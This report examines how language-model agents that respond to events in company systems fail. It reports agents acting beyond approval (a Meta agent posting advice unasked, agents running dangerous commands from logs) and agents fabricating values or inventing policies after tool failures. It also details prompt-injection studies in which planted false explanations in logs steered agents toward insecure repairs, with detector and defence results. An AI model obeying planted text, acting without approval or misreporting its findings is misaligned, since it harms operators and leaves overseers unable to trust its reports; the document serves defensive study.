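# Language-model agents that respond to events in company systems: how they fail, and how failures spread between organisations

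## What an event-response agent is and how it reaches company systems

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An event-response agent is a language model that starts working when something happens in a company's software, such as a payment error or a burst of failed logins. It investigates using tools the company has connected to it, then recommends a response or carries one out. Engineers call much of this work "AIOps", short for AI for IT operations. Security teams, customer-service departments and software developers use agents with the same design.

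An event-response agent takes ordinary actions, such as restarting a service, cutting a computer off from the network, locking an account or answering a customer. A language model now chooses the action after reading what the company's systems have recorded. The effects can spread outside the company. For example, a supplier that receives an agent's message may have its own agent reading the inbox.

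Giving models tools is a recent practice. When Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote *LLMs and Tool Use* for Schneier on Security in September 2023, most AI tools could recommend a pizza but not order one. They drew a distinction that still holds between tools that look things up, which carry a modest risk, and tools that send messages to outsiders or operate machines, which carry a much larger one. They also said that combining the two kinds raises the risk of each, and an event-response agent often combines them.

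### The basic terms

An *event* is a change that software records and can react to, such as an error, a failed login, a ticket or an incoming message. An *alert* is a notice that monitoring software sends when events match a rule or look abnormal, for example when a website returns too many "page not found" errors in a few minutes.

*Telemetry* is the data a computer system records about itself. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) divides it into logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as processor load) and traces (the path of one request through the services that handled it).

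A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act on company systems. To restart a service, for example, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool ("restart") and fills in the details ("checkout service"). The surrounding software executes the request, usually through an *API*, an interface through which one program requests data or an action from another. It then returns the result to the model as text. An agent's reach therefore depends on the tools the company connects and on the permissions of the account under which they run.

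This report refers throughout to two kinds of action. *Remediation* is meant to remove a fault, for instance by restarting a service or reversing an update. *Containment* is meant to stop an intruder, for instance by isolating a computer.

### An invented retailer

An online retailer's monitoring software might raise 10,000 alerts a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. About 10 would concern a real attack or a serious fault. The rest would come from over-sensitive rules, unusual but harmless activity, and faults that clear up on their own.

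The retailer has connected a language model to its telemetry, its ticket system and its list of recent software updates. The agent can restart services, which is remediation, and isolate servers or lock accounts, which are forms of containment. It can also message suppliers. A message changes nothing on the retailer's own computers, but it is the only one of the four actions sent directly to another organisation.

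### One alert, from the rule to the fix

Pasquini and colleagues describe an agent's work as a cycle of activation, analysis and solution. A night-time alert at the retailer illustrates this cycle.

**Activation.** At 02:10 the checkout service is failing on 6% of requests, which triggers an alert rule with a 2% threshold. The alert then has to reach the agent. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a real example from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. An alarm goes first to a notification service, which starts a small program. The program fetches a secret key, signs the alarm data with it and sends the data to the agent's webhook, a web address at which software receives messages from other software. The signature lets the receiver check where the alarm came from, but the telemetry behind the alarm may still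 be false because outsiders can manipulate some of it.

Agents also start from tickets, chat messages or a person's request. AWS's agent first compares each new incident with the investigations already under way, typically looking back 20 minutes. It then either links the incident to one of them or opens a new investigation, according to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*. This avoids much duplicate work when one broken database sets off forty alerts. However, a mistaken link can add a real attack to an unrelated investigation until an operator notices and separates the two.

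**Analysis.** The retailer's agent first searches the checkout logs and finds that requests to the stock database are timing out. It then retrieves the database's measurements, which show every available connection in use since 01:58. Next, it checks the list of updates and finds that a new version of the stock service was installed at 01:55. Finally, it retrieves several traces, which show that each purchase now opens three database connections instead of one. The software adds each result to the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next query, so nobody has to write the sequence in advance.

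**Solution.** The agent states a cause (the 01:55 update exhausts the database connections) and a fix (reverse the update). The output then goes either to a person, who carries out the fix, or to software that executes it. Pasquini and colleagues call the first arrangement human-in-the-loop and the second fully autonomous.

The retailer's agent can't reverse updates. It can restart the stock service, but that only frees the connections until they fill up again. An agent that can only restart services will often mistake restarting for a solution. Here, the agent should wake an engineer and pass on the diagnosis, and perhaps restart the service in the meantime.

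Some products check the result after the agent acts. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* gives the example of an alert that a service's memory use has reached 94%. The agent recommends a restart because one helped last time. Memory use then falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident resolved. This is weak confirmation, because a restart clears memory whatever had filled it, so the drop confirms that the restart worked without showing what caused the high memory use.

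### Fixed rules and chosen actions

Companies automated their responses to events long before language models. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes platforms that security teams use to run predefined playbooks, in which a fixed rule triggers a fixed action. The retailer might lock any account for 15 minutes after five failed logins in a minute. The rule will annoy customers who have forgotten their passwords, but an engineer can read it, see exactly when it applies and test every branch in an afternoon.

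A fixed rule handles only cases that somebody foresaw. Suppose a customer writes, "When I open my basket, I see another person's address." No threshold has been crossed and no server reports an error, but a model can read the sentence, connect it with an update to the software that stores baskets, and treat it as a possible data leak. Microsoft similarly argues that a script repeats the same action whatever the context, whereas its own agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and giving it more capacity in another.

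That flexibility also makes an agent hard to test. If the retailer's agent can choose among 20 queries in each of five rounds, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of queries, even before counting variations in what the logs contain. Models also commonly generate text with some randomness, so the same alert can lead to different actions on different days. The company can therefore test only a sample of cases, whereas it could test every case for the login rule.

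The retailer can combine methods. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, point out that older methods, which trace faults along a map of service dependencies, are often cheaper to run and easier to interpret. They ask how agents can complement these methods without masking them. The retailer could sensibly keep fixed rules for the patterns it knows well and pass the rest to the agent.

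### Four places where companies use them

The checkout fault belongs to IT operations, which aims to keep services running. Security operations follow a similar process, but the stakes are different. Habibzadeh and colleagues divide the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches for intruders, into detection, analysis and response. Junior analysts sort the incoming alerts and pass the suspicious ones to more experienced colleagues. Sorting is the natural first job for an agent because it consists largely of reading and comparing records. Isolating a server can stop an intruder, but it is a riskier job to give an agent because it can also cut paying customers off from a healthy server.

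In customer support, the event is a message from a customer and the response may cost money. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), a report on Amazon's December conference, mentions refunds among the tasks companies rely on agents to do. It also describes Greenlight, a new AWS service that turns written instructions into rules that software can check separately from the model. This separate check is needed because a support agent takes its main input from the customer, who stands to gain from its decision.

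The fourth setting is the code repository, where developers store and discuss their software. The event is a bug report or the outcome of an investigation, and the response is a change to the code. In one AWS walkthrough, a coding agent called Kiro receives a description of the fix, edits the files on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. The change reaches the running system only after a developer reviews and approves it. This is a good place for a human check because the reviewer sees the exact change before it takes effect. However, Kiro runs without interactive prompts and with permission to use a command line, so the review happens after it has already executed commands on the build machine.

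### What current products may do without approval

"Autonomous" is too loose a word for comparing products. Bilal and colleagues offer something more exact. They describe each level of autonomy *k* as a set of three things:

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ, *W*ₖ, *G*ₖ)

In simplified notation, *R* is the set of tools the agent can use to read, *W* is the set it can use to make changes, and *G* is the set of gates it cannot bypass, such as an approval or a policy check. Two agents with the same model and tools can have completely different gates.

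**Azure SRE Agent** is Microsoft's product for its Azure cloud ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services available). According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, an administrator must approve each change to Azure infrastructure in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode the agent makes the change and reports it. In both modes, Microsoft blocks deletions and all commands that touch its store of passwords and keys.

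The approval button in Review mode appears only for infrastructure changes. The agent can send emails and post to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, without approval unless the company adds its own control. If the retailer used this product, its agent would need approval to restart the checkout service but not to email a supplier.

Second, a new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, the setting that governs how the agent handles incoming alerts, starts in Autonomous mode and takes precedence. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before giving it more autonomy. A new agent also has only read access, so it can't change anything until somebody grants it more. But if a company grants write access and leaves the plan's default unchanged, the agent will act on live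 systems without asking first, so companies should set the mode by hand on every plan.

**AWS Ops Agent**, called AWS DevOps Agent until Amazon introduced the new version in December 2026, is more restrictive about changes. It starts investigating when an alert or ticket arrives and posts its findings to tickets and chat channels. A separate feature, which AWS's *What's new* dates to 25 August 2026, lets it change a customer's systems. This feature is off by default, and once a customer turns it on, an operator must request and approve each change.

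In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) had AWS's agent try to repair two deliberately broken networks. In the first, the agent proposed restoring a missing firewall rule, but the product refused to carry out the plan because that operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, the agent asked for permission to add a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the connection came back. The agent refuses some actions, such as deleting resources, even when an operator approves them. Since December, according to AWS's *Document history*, operators can run a plan one stage at a time and roll changes back.

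**Microsoft Defender**, a security suite, acts with the least human involvement. Its "attack disruption" feature isolates devices and contains user accounts when it detects an attack in progress. Microsoft presents it as a containment feature rather than as a language-model agent. Microsoft's *Configure attack disruption* recommends a setting that removes threats automatically, and even the intermediate setting lets the feature act without manual approval. By contrast, Microsoft recommends human review when its general-purpose SRE agent handles a security alert. The two recommendations are compatible because Defender draws on a small set of containment actions, while the SRE agent can issue almost any Azure command that its permissions allow.

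Customers can supervise agents more closely than the products require. At Amazon's December conference, Delta Air Lines said its agents currently work under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

### The case for deployment

The strongest reason to deploy an agent is the number of alerts. If analysts at the retailer spent three minutes on each alert, they would need 500 hours, or more than 62 eight-hour shifts, to check one day's alerts and find about ten real problems. No retailer of this kind has enough staff for that, so people skim, mute the noisiest rules and leave much of the queue unread. It is therefore often fair to compare an agent's review of an alert with no review, rather than with an analyst's.

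Hiring will not close the gap soon. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite industry estimates of between 1.8 and 4 million unfilled security jobs worldwide, and describe analysts who burn out on repetitive sorting and miss real threats among false alarms. An agent does not tire, and a company can run many copies. At four minutes per investigation, the retailer would need about 28 copies running at once to investigate every alert.

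The second argument is that attackers move quickly. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, in which Defender isolated the affected device and stopped the attack within 128 seconds. A person who has to wake up, log in and read the alert will rarely match that. This is only one incident, and Microsoft, which sells Defender, chose it. In an AWS demonstration, the company's language-model agent traced a surge of server errors to a recent code update in four minutes. That is quick for a diagnosis, but Defender took about half the time. The QNET example suggests that when seconds count, a narrow automatic action like Defender's works better than a long investigation by a model.

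At night the benefit depends on the approval mode. In Review mode somebody still has to approve the agent's action at 3:47, although they now have a proposed cause and the supporting evidence on the screen. The engineer can sleep only if the agent acts without approval, and then nobody is awake to notice its mistakes.

Amazon's Swami Sivasubramanian claimed "3–5x faster incident resolution" for the AWS agent, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026). This figure comes from the seller's product launch, not from an independent trial that compared similar incidents with and without the agent. Such a trial would also have to count the hours that engineers lose to wrong diagnoses. Those hours could be considerable, since AWS Fundamentals' *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it* praises the agent's ability to surface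 evidence but warns that it can confidently name the wrong cause.

Practitioners and researchers make much the same distinction between investigating and acting. Vladyslav Budichenko, in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides for a 2026 conference of reliability engineers, would trust agents to sort alerts and connect evidence across tools, but wants people to verify autonomous execution and final decisions. Bilal and colleagues reviewed the research and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much thinner evidence for agents that change configurations or execute fixes. The retailer therefore has good grounds to let its agent investigate. Letting it also isolate a server at two in the morning is a separate decision, which faster diagnosis alone does not justify.

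## Listing what the agent reads and who can falsify it

An agent's diagnosis depends on the records it reads. The retailer's agent blamed the 01:55 update because the logs, the database measurements, the update list and the traces all pointed to it. If one of those records had been wrong, the agent could have blamed the wrong change with equal confidence. The retailer should therefore list everything the agent reads before testing it or letting it act.

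A *false input* is anything inaccurate that the agent reads, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. The *provenance* of a record is where it came from and who could have written or altered it. For each input, the list should include who can write to it, how it could be false, and how someone would notice if it were.

### Making the list

The agent's tools are the best starting point, because the agent reads nearly everything through them. For each tool, an engineer takes one real record of each type the tool returns and asks who chose the value in each field.

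In the log entry for a failed login, the retailer's server supplies the time and the name of the service, and the visitor types the username. The visitor's browser sends a description of itself, which the visitor can change to any text. The visitor has less control over the network address, since they can switch to another address but can't write a sentence in that field. An engineer who recorded only "login logs: written by our server" would miss that visitors control parts of the entry.

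Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, divide cloud logs in the same way, into fields the cloud provider determines and fields the client supplies. Their agent investigates intruders who touch a decoy storage area, and it groups records using only the provider's fields. An intruder can give a file any name, but the provider records which credential was used for the request. In their prototype, the client's text still reaches the model unprotected, and they say that nobody should put such a system into production until that changes.

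For the retailer, the finished list might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | How it could be false | How that would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Monitoring software; anyone who can cause errors | A rule counts harmless activity, or an outsider provokes it | Orders continue at the normal rate |
| Measurements | The retailer's servers; outsiders can push up traffic and error counts | A sensor sticks or a clock drifts | A separate measurement of the same thing disagrees |
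| Logs | The retailer's software, which copies in visitors' text | Entries are missing, or a visitor's text gives a false cause | Test orders are absent from the log, or a username field contains advice |
| Traces | The retailer's software, which copies in web addresses | The software records only some requests | A request in the logs has no trace |
| Tickets | Staff and customers | The writer is mistaken or lying | Records of the customer's account don't match the complaint |
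| Update list | Developers and release software | Somebody changed a server by hand | The server runs a different version from the one on the list |
| Repair instructions | Any employee with access to the wiki | They describe an old system | They name services that no longer exist |
| Supplier messages | The supplier's staff or agents; anyone who takes over the account | The supplier is wrong, or the sender is someone else | A phone call to a known contact contradicts the message |
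| Tool results | The tool's own software | A failed search returns an empty list | A search for a record known to exist also finds nothing |

The last column takes the most work. A check helps only if it doesn't share the weakness of what it checks. Suppose the retailer calculates its error rate by counting error entries in the checkout log. If the log loses half its entries, the error rate falls by about half, so it still agrees with the log. The number of completed payments, which comes from the bank, would be a better check.

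The agent's own past reports also belong on the list. If the agent consults last month's incident reports to see which repairs worked, it uses any wrong diagnosis in them as evidence when diagnosing new incidents.

### False inputs that nobody intended

**Broken sensors and clocks.** In the checkout fault, the database was recorded as running out of connections at 01:58, three minutes after the update. Suppose the database server's clock was five minutes fast. Then the connections ran out at 01:53, before the update, so the update can't have caused the problem. The error would show in the traces, because the database's answers would appear to arrive five minutes before the database sent them. But the agent would have to compare the times to notice, and nothing in the alert would prompt it to.

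**Missing logs.** A search for errors finds nothing if a service has no errors, but also if it has stopped writing logs. The retailer can detect missing logs by having software place a test order every minute. An hour of checkout logs should then contain 60 test orders. If it contains only 41, the agent should not treat the absence of errors as evidence that checkout is working.

**Outdated instructions.** In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a meeting at Amazon about recent outages in its online shop. Amazon says that in one of these incidents an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune also relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved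 AI tools and none involved AI-written code. This dispute is about the number of incidents and does not affect the account of the wiki. In that incident, having an engineer between the tool and the change did not stop the bad advice from being followed.

Logs and closed tickets can also contain old instructions. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models access to cloud logs and to tools for running commands. The test software intercepted the commands before they could do harm. Some of the logs were harmless controls, including reports of incidents already resolved. On these controls, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still issued commands that the test classed as dangerous in 22 of 50 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9 of 50. The other six models each did so in at most 2 of 50. When Shah told the models to investigate and report without executing fixes, the number fell to zero for all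 eight.

### A failed search that looks like an empty one

Suppose the retailer's agent searches the firewall logs for connections from a suspicious address. The log store is overloaded, so the search fails and the tool returns an empty list. The agent mistakes the failed search for one that found no connections, reports that the address never connected, and closes the alert.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines this kind of fault as a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or unsuitable information, without the agent or the user learning of the limitation. In one of its examples, a tool returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". If the retailer's log tool returned the same fraction of an hour of evenly spread entries, oldest first, the agent would see only the first six minutes and would miss an error that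 began in the last five minutes of the hour.

Agents recognise announced failures much more often than hidden ones. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models in which the experimenters deliberately made tools fail. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. Even the 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Asking them to check the result after every call did not eliminate the difference.

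Once an agent has accepted a bad result, it may build on it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment the agent first accepts faulty data, before any retry. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Report forms may make this worse. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that a model given ten fields and evidence for six will fill in all ten, and that the four invented values will sound just like the others. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it is easy to let the agent write "unknown" in any field.

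Failed calls are easy to handle. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it plainly. The retailer's engineers can therefore make each tool state with its results whether the search finished, what period it covered, how many records matched and how many it returned. The agent could then distinguish "0 matches in a complete search" from "search timed out after 10 seconds".

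This won't work for every tool. As *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, a search engine that looks for relevant documents can't detect that it has failed. If the retailer's wiki has no page on a new payment service, the search may return a page on the old one without an error.

The retailer also has to decide what the agent should do when it detects a problem. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sets a sensible standard. If a tool the agent needs keeps failing, the agent should report this and say that it can't produce a reliable result. If two sources conflict, it should report the conflict and not take the disputed action. An agent that chooses one source without reporting the conflict fails the test, even if it chooses the right one.

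All these figures come from test environments rather than live incidents at companies. Bilal and colleagues distinguish between evidence from evaluated operations agents and evidence carried over from other kinds of agent, and warn against reporting the carried-over evidence as if it had been validated in a live deployment. The retailer can rely on the general pattern, but it should deliberately break its own tools to measure how often its agent detects the fault.

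### Why an internal log can contain an outsider's words

Outsiders can get false statements into a company's logs even though the company's own software writes the logs and outsiders can't edit them. If a visitor types a sentence into the username box, the login service will correctly record that somebody tried to log in under that "name". Nobody has tampered with the log, and the digital signature on an alert would still be valid, but the agent may read the visitor's sentence ten minutes later while looking for the cause of a fault.

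The records an agent reads during an incident are especially likely to contain text written by outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues observe that well-designed applications record an error together with the user input that led to it, because engineers need that input to find the fault. Outsiders can also influence metrics. Someone who sends enough failing requests will raise the error rate and may set off the alert that starts the agent, so the same person can affect both when the agent runs and what it reads.

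The problem is worse in security work, where attackers produce much of the evidence. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) note that an attacker can choose the web addresses, browser descriptions and attempted usernames that appear in security logs. The same request can therefore contain both the attack and text meant for the model that will investigate it.

### One stream of text

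*Prompt injection* is text that an outsider places in a model's input to change what the model does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older problem, to explain why it is so hard to prevent.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website might build a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who typed part of a command could then take control of the database. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

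A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the company's instructions, the alert, the logs and the visitor's text as one sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark some passages as data and train the model to give them less authority. This makes attacks harder, but the model can still misjudge which passages to follow. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they eliminated the database problem. He advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

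Outsiders can exploit this weakness in two ways. They can write an *inserted command*, an instruction to abandon the task and do something else. Such commands look out of place in a log, and developers train models to resist them. Outsiders can also write a *false explanation*, a believable cause for the fault the agent is investigating, usually with a matching repair. The agent adopts it without departing from its task, because the company asked it to find a cause and a repair.

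Training a model to disobey commands in its data does little against false explanations, because they can mislead it without giving it a command. The model also cannot tell whether an explanation is true by reading it more carefully, since "The last update caused this" may be a visitor's lie or an engineer's correct note. The agent has to identify who wrote it or check the claim against something the writer could not influence.

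Agents are often poor at this kind of checking even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *SREGym* (2026), a test of agents on simulated system failures, all the agents treated the first plausible abnormality as the fault, even when it was unrelated. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it did not fit their first explanation. An attacker could therefore mislead such an agent by planting a plausible explanation where the agent will find it first.

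### The "AI Oops" experiment

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider with no password and no knowledge of a company's internal systems could use false explanations to steer an agent. The outsider causes errors that the application records along with some of the outsider's text. In that text, the outsider blames the errors on a false cause and suggests a repair that would make the system less secure.

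The experiment used three demonstration applications: a social network, a hotel booking service and an online shop with a catalogue, shopping carts and payments. None had a real fault at the start. Each agent had one of two designs. *ReAct* alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while *Flash* adds supervision of the workflow and can draw on past failures. Both kinds of agent could read logs, measurements and traces, run commands and submit a solution, with a limit of 35 steps. Each ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

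The researchers tried to induce three harmful repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with a known security flaw, and weakening a security setting. They tested 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations five times each, for 180 trials, and rebuilt the application before every trial.

The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the trials. The rate was 97% for the social network, 92% for the shop and 82% for the hotel service. The hotel service was harder to attack because outsiders could write only to the web addresses in its traces, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. The shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not write to, so its agent was less likely to see the planted text. The rate varied little with the agent's design, at 91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash.

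Attacks succeeded somewhat less often on the newer model, at 84% on GPT-4.1 compared with 96% on GPT-4o. The paper suggests that more advanced models more often notice that the planted text has no good reason to be in a log. Even so, GPT-4.1 with the Flash design accepted the false explanation in 82% of trials.

The researchers tried ten standard inserted commands three times each in the setting that had been easiest to attack, the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of cases, ignored it in 42.9% and ran out of steps in the rest. A company that tested only with inserted commands would have found no successful attacks on an agent that false explanations could steer nearly every time.

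The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it in its diagnosis, although the planted text had not mentioned the version. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest. Human approval therefore protects less than it appears to, unless the reviewer can see which record each claim came from and who could have written that record.

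The 90% figure counts proposed repairs that matched the attacker's aim, not completed break-ins. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes, so a high error rate is unlikely, but a rate of several per cent is still possible. The applications also had no real fault to compete with the false explanation. In a live incident, evidence of a real fault might draw the agent away from the planted text or make that text seem more believable.

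### What tests on newer models show

The two model versions in the experiment date from August 2024 and April 2025, and later models handle inserted commands much better.

The best evidence covering several models comes from Shah's *LogJack*, which planted commands in cloud logs. Each model received 32 planted texts five times each, for a total of 160 trials, under a prompt that allowed it to fix problems. Llama 3.3 70B executed the planted command exactly in 86.2% of trials and GPT-4o in 52.5%. Among the 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

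Shah's inserted commands worked on GPT-4o 52.5% of the time, while those in the "AI Oops" experiment all failed. This is probably because many of Shah's commands were disguised as a company's normal repair procedures, which makes them partly commands and partly false explanations. GPT-4o resisted one obvious command in all five trials and obeyed one with an official-looking reference number in all five.

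The planted text probably influenced Sonnet even though the model never obeyed it. In 31 of its 160 trials, Sonnet issued a different command that the test classed as dangerous, and it issued no such commands on the harmless logs. The test identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, which Shah admits is crude.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 and a smaller model, Flash-Lite, on security alerts. The researchers ran each case with and without instruction-like text in the fields that an attacker could write to. In the first round, neither model closed an alert because of the text. However, the text appeared in only seven of Gemini 4's cases, and a model that wrongly closed one in three such alerts would still close none of the seven about 6% of the time. In a second round, the researchers put text in every such field of the attack's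 own records. Flash-Lite closed one case because of it, and Gemini 4 again closed none. The researchers call fixed strings like these a weak test.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that inserted commands succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against well-defended agents, while false data that resembled trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

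None of these tests repeats the "AI Oops" experiment on a 2026 model, so the 90% figure may well be too high for a current agent. A much lower rate could still be a serious problem, because an outsider can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 14 attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The retailer would have a good chance of noticing 14 attempts only if somebody were looking for them.

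### Removing outsiders' text

Filters that look for suspicious wording have done badly in these tests. Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors on their false explanations. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts in cloud logs and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside the logs. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always rephrase.

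Marking the outsider's text helps more. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on artificial security logs. Planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average with no defence, and in 11.8% when they tagged each field as untrusted and restricted the model to fixed answers. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of planted text distorted 96% of undefended summaries by making the model omit the attack or play it down. It never made the model label an attack as harmless, so checking the labels would have missed the distortion.

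Pasquini and colleagues propose a more thorough defence, *AIOpsShield*, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the defender sends a harmless marker through the application's public pages and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write wherever the marker appears. A language model then drafts a template for each type of record, showing which part the outsider controls. The social network needed 84 templates, the shop 132 and the hotel service only 12. Those 12 types of record were still enough for the attack on the hotel service to succeed 82% of the time.

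While the agent is working, the software uses the templates to replace each piece of outsider text with a neutral label. A failed login under a sentence-long "username" becomes a failed login by "User#12". The same text always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that User#12 failed 400 times. Engineers can read the original record. Even if the retailer never used the rest of the defence, the marker test would help it complete its input list.

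When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To check whether the defence made an agent worse at ordinary fault-finding, they ran a GPT-4.1 agent three times on each of 12 tasks, with and without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agent failed five of the tasks every time, with or without the defence, so only the other seven could have shown a drop in performance. The faults were also things like a wrong port number or a missing database user, which an engineer can diagnose without reading anything a customer wrote.

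Other tasks depend on the outsider's text. If a customer writes that they can see another person's address, removing the message would leave the agent with nothing to investigate. Security analysts often recognise an attack from the web address the attacker requested. The retailer could therefore use this defence when its agent investigates the checkout service, but would need other protection when the agent handles customer messages and many security alerts.

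The defence has gaps even in IT operations. It misses any field that the marker never reached and any record too irregular for a template, and the researchers recommend that a person check the templates. It covers only telemetry, so it does not protect against a poisoned tool or a false statement in a wiki. It also does not correct numbers, so an outsider who causes thousands of errors will still change the error rate. It does not catch a drifting clock or a failed search. The templates describe the software as it was during setup, so the retailer would have to repeat the marker test whenever an update changed what its services record.

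## Testing how often the agent's diagnosis is right

An agent can read accurate records and still draw the wrong conclusion. The retailer can't reliably spot these errors by reading the agent's reports, because right and wrong diagnoses look much alike. It has to test the agent on cases with known answers and count the mistakes.

### Why a convincing report proves little

A language model produces likely text, so it can write an incident report that looks complete, with a cause, supporting details and a repair, even when it has found only half of the evidence.

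In the checkout fault, the agent had every record it needed and correctly blamed the 01:55 update. If the update list had been unavailable, the agent would still have seen the database run out of connections at 01:58, and it might have written: "A rise in purchases exhausted the database connections. Raise the connection limit." This report would be wrong, but as clear and specific as the correct one.

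*OpenRCA*, an early test of diagnosis, used 335 failures from three companies' systems. According to Budichenko, the best agent found the cause of 11.34% of them, and the models sounded confident whether or not they were right. Newer models score far higher on similar tests, but a confident tone is still no evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

People can act on an agent's wrong answers. In 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

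A Meta spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. Futurism reported that the spokesperson also said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that other checks would have prevented the incident. A label saying "automated" evidently did not prompt those checks, and the employee could not have judged from it whether this answer was right.

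A wrong explanation can also hide a fault by making evidence of it look like expected behaviour. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, complained that it logged them out when they switched devices. The company's support bot replied that this was expected under a new login policy. The bot called the policy "a core security feature", according to eWeek, but no such policy existed (Goldman, *A customer support AI went rogue*, 2025). Cursor's co-founder later apologised and said that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

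### How much of the evidence agents find

In security work, a diagnosis has to cover everything the intruder did, because a team that misses one stolen password may leave the intruder a way back in. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an attack an agent can document. It contains 56 attacks reconstructed from published reports and hidden among normal activity. Less than 0.07% of its 16.4 million log records belong to an attack.

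Each agent received three leads, only one of which came from the attack. It searched the logs and submitted a report that cited records for each claim. The researchers then checked whether those records proved each of the attacker's actions. One record might show that process 4312 created a malicious file, and another that process 4312 was the web server. An agent needs both to prove that the web server created the file. With all log sources available, 70.1% of the provable actions required at least two records.

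The main comparison used eleven models and ten of the attacks. On average, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the available logs could prove, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0%. The models differed widely. With all log sources available, GPT-6 Astra retrieved sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. An agent that only looked up the three leads would have retrieved sufficient evidence for 16.4%.

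The researchers also removed log sources to see whether the agents could adapt. When the logs included only records from individual computers and servers, the share of actions with adequate citations fell from 27.5% to 25.9%, counting only actions that both the full and reduced logs could prove. Of the actions that had been well supported with the full logs, 35.5% no longer were, but the agents made up for most of these losses by documenting other actions.

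For 72.7% of the lost actions, the agent never retrieved the full evidence. For the other 27.3%, it retrieved the evidence but left some of it out of the citations. In one investigation, the records proving how a malicious file arrived were still available, but the agent tried to search a web log that no longer existed and never found them.

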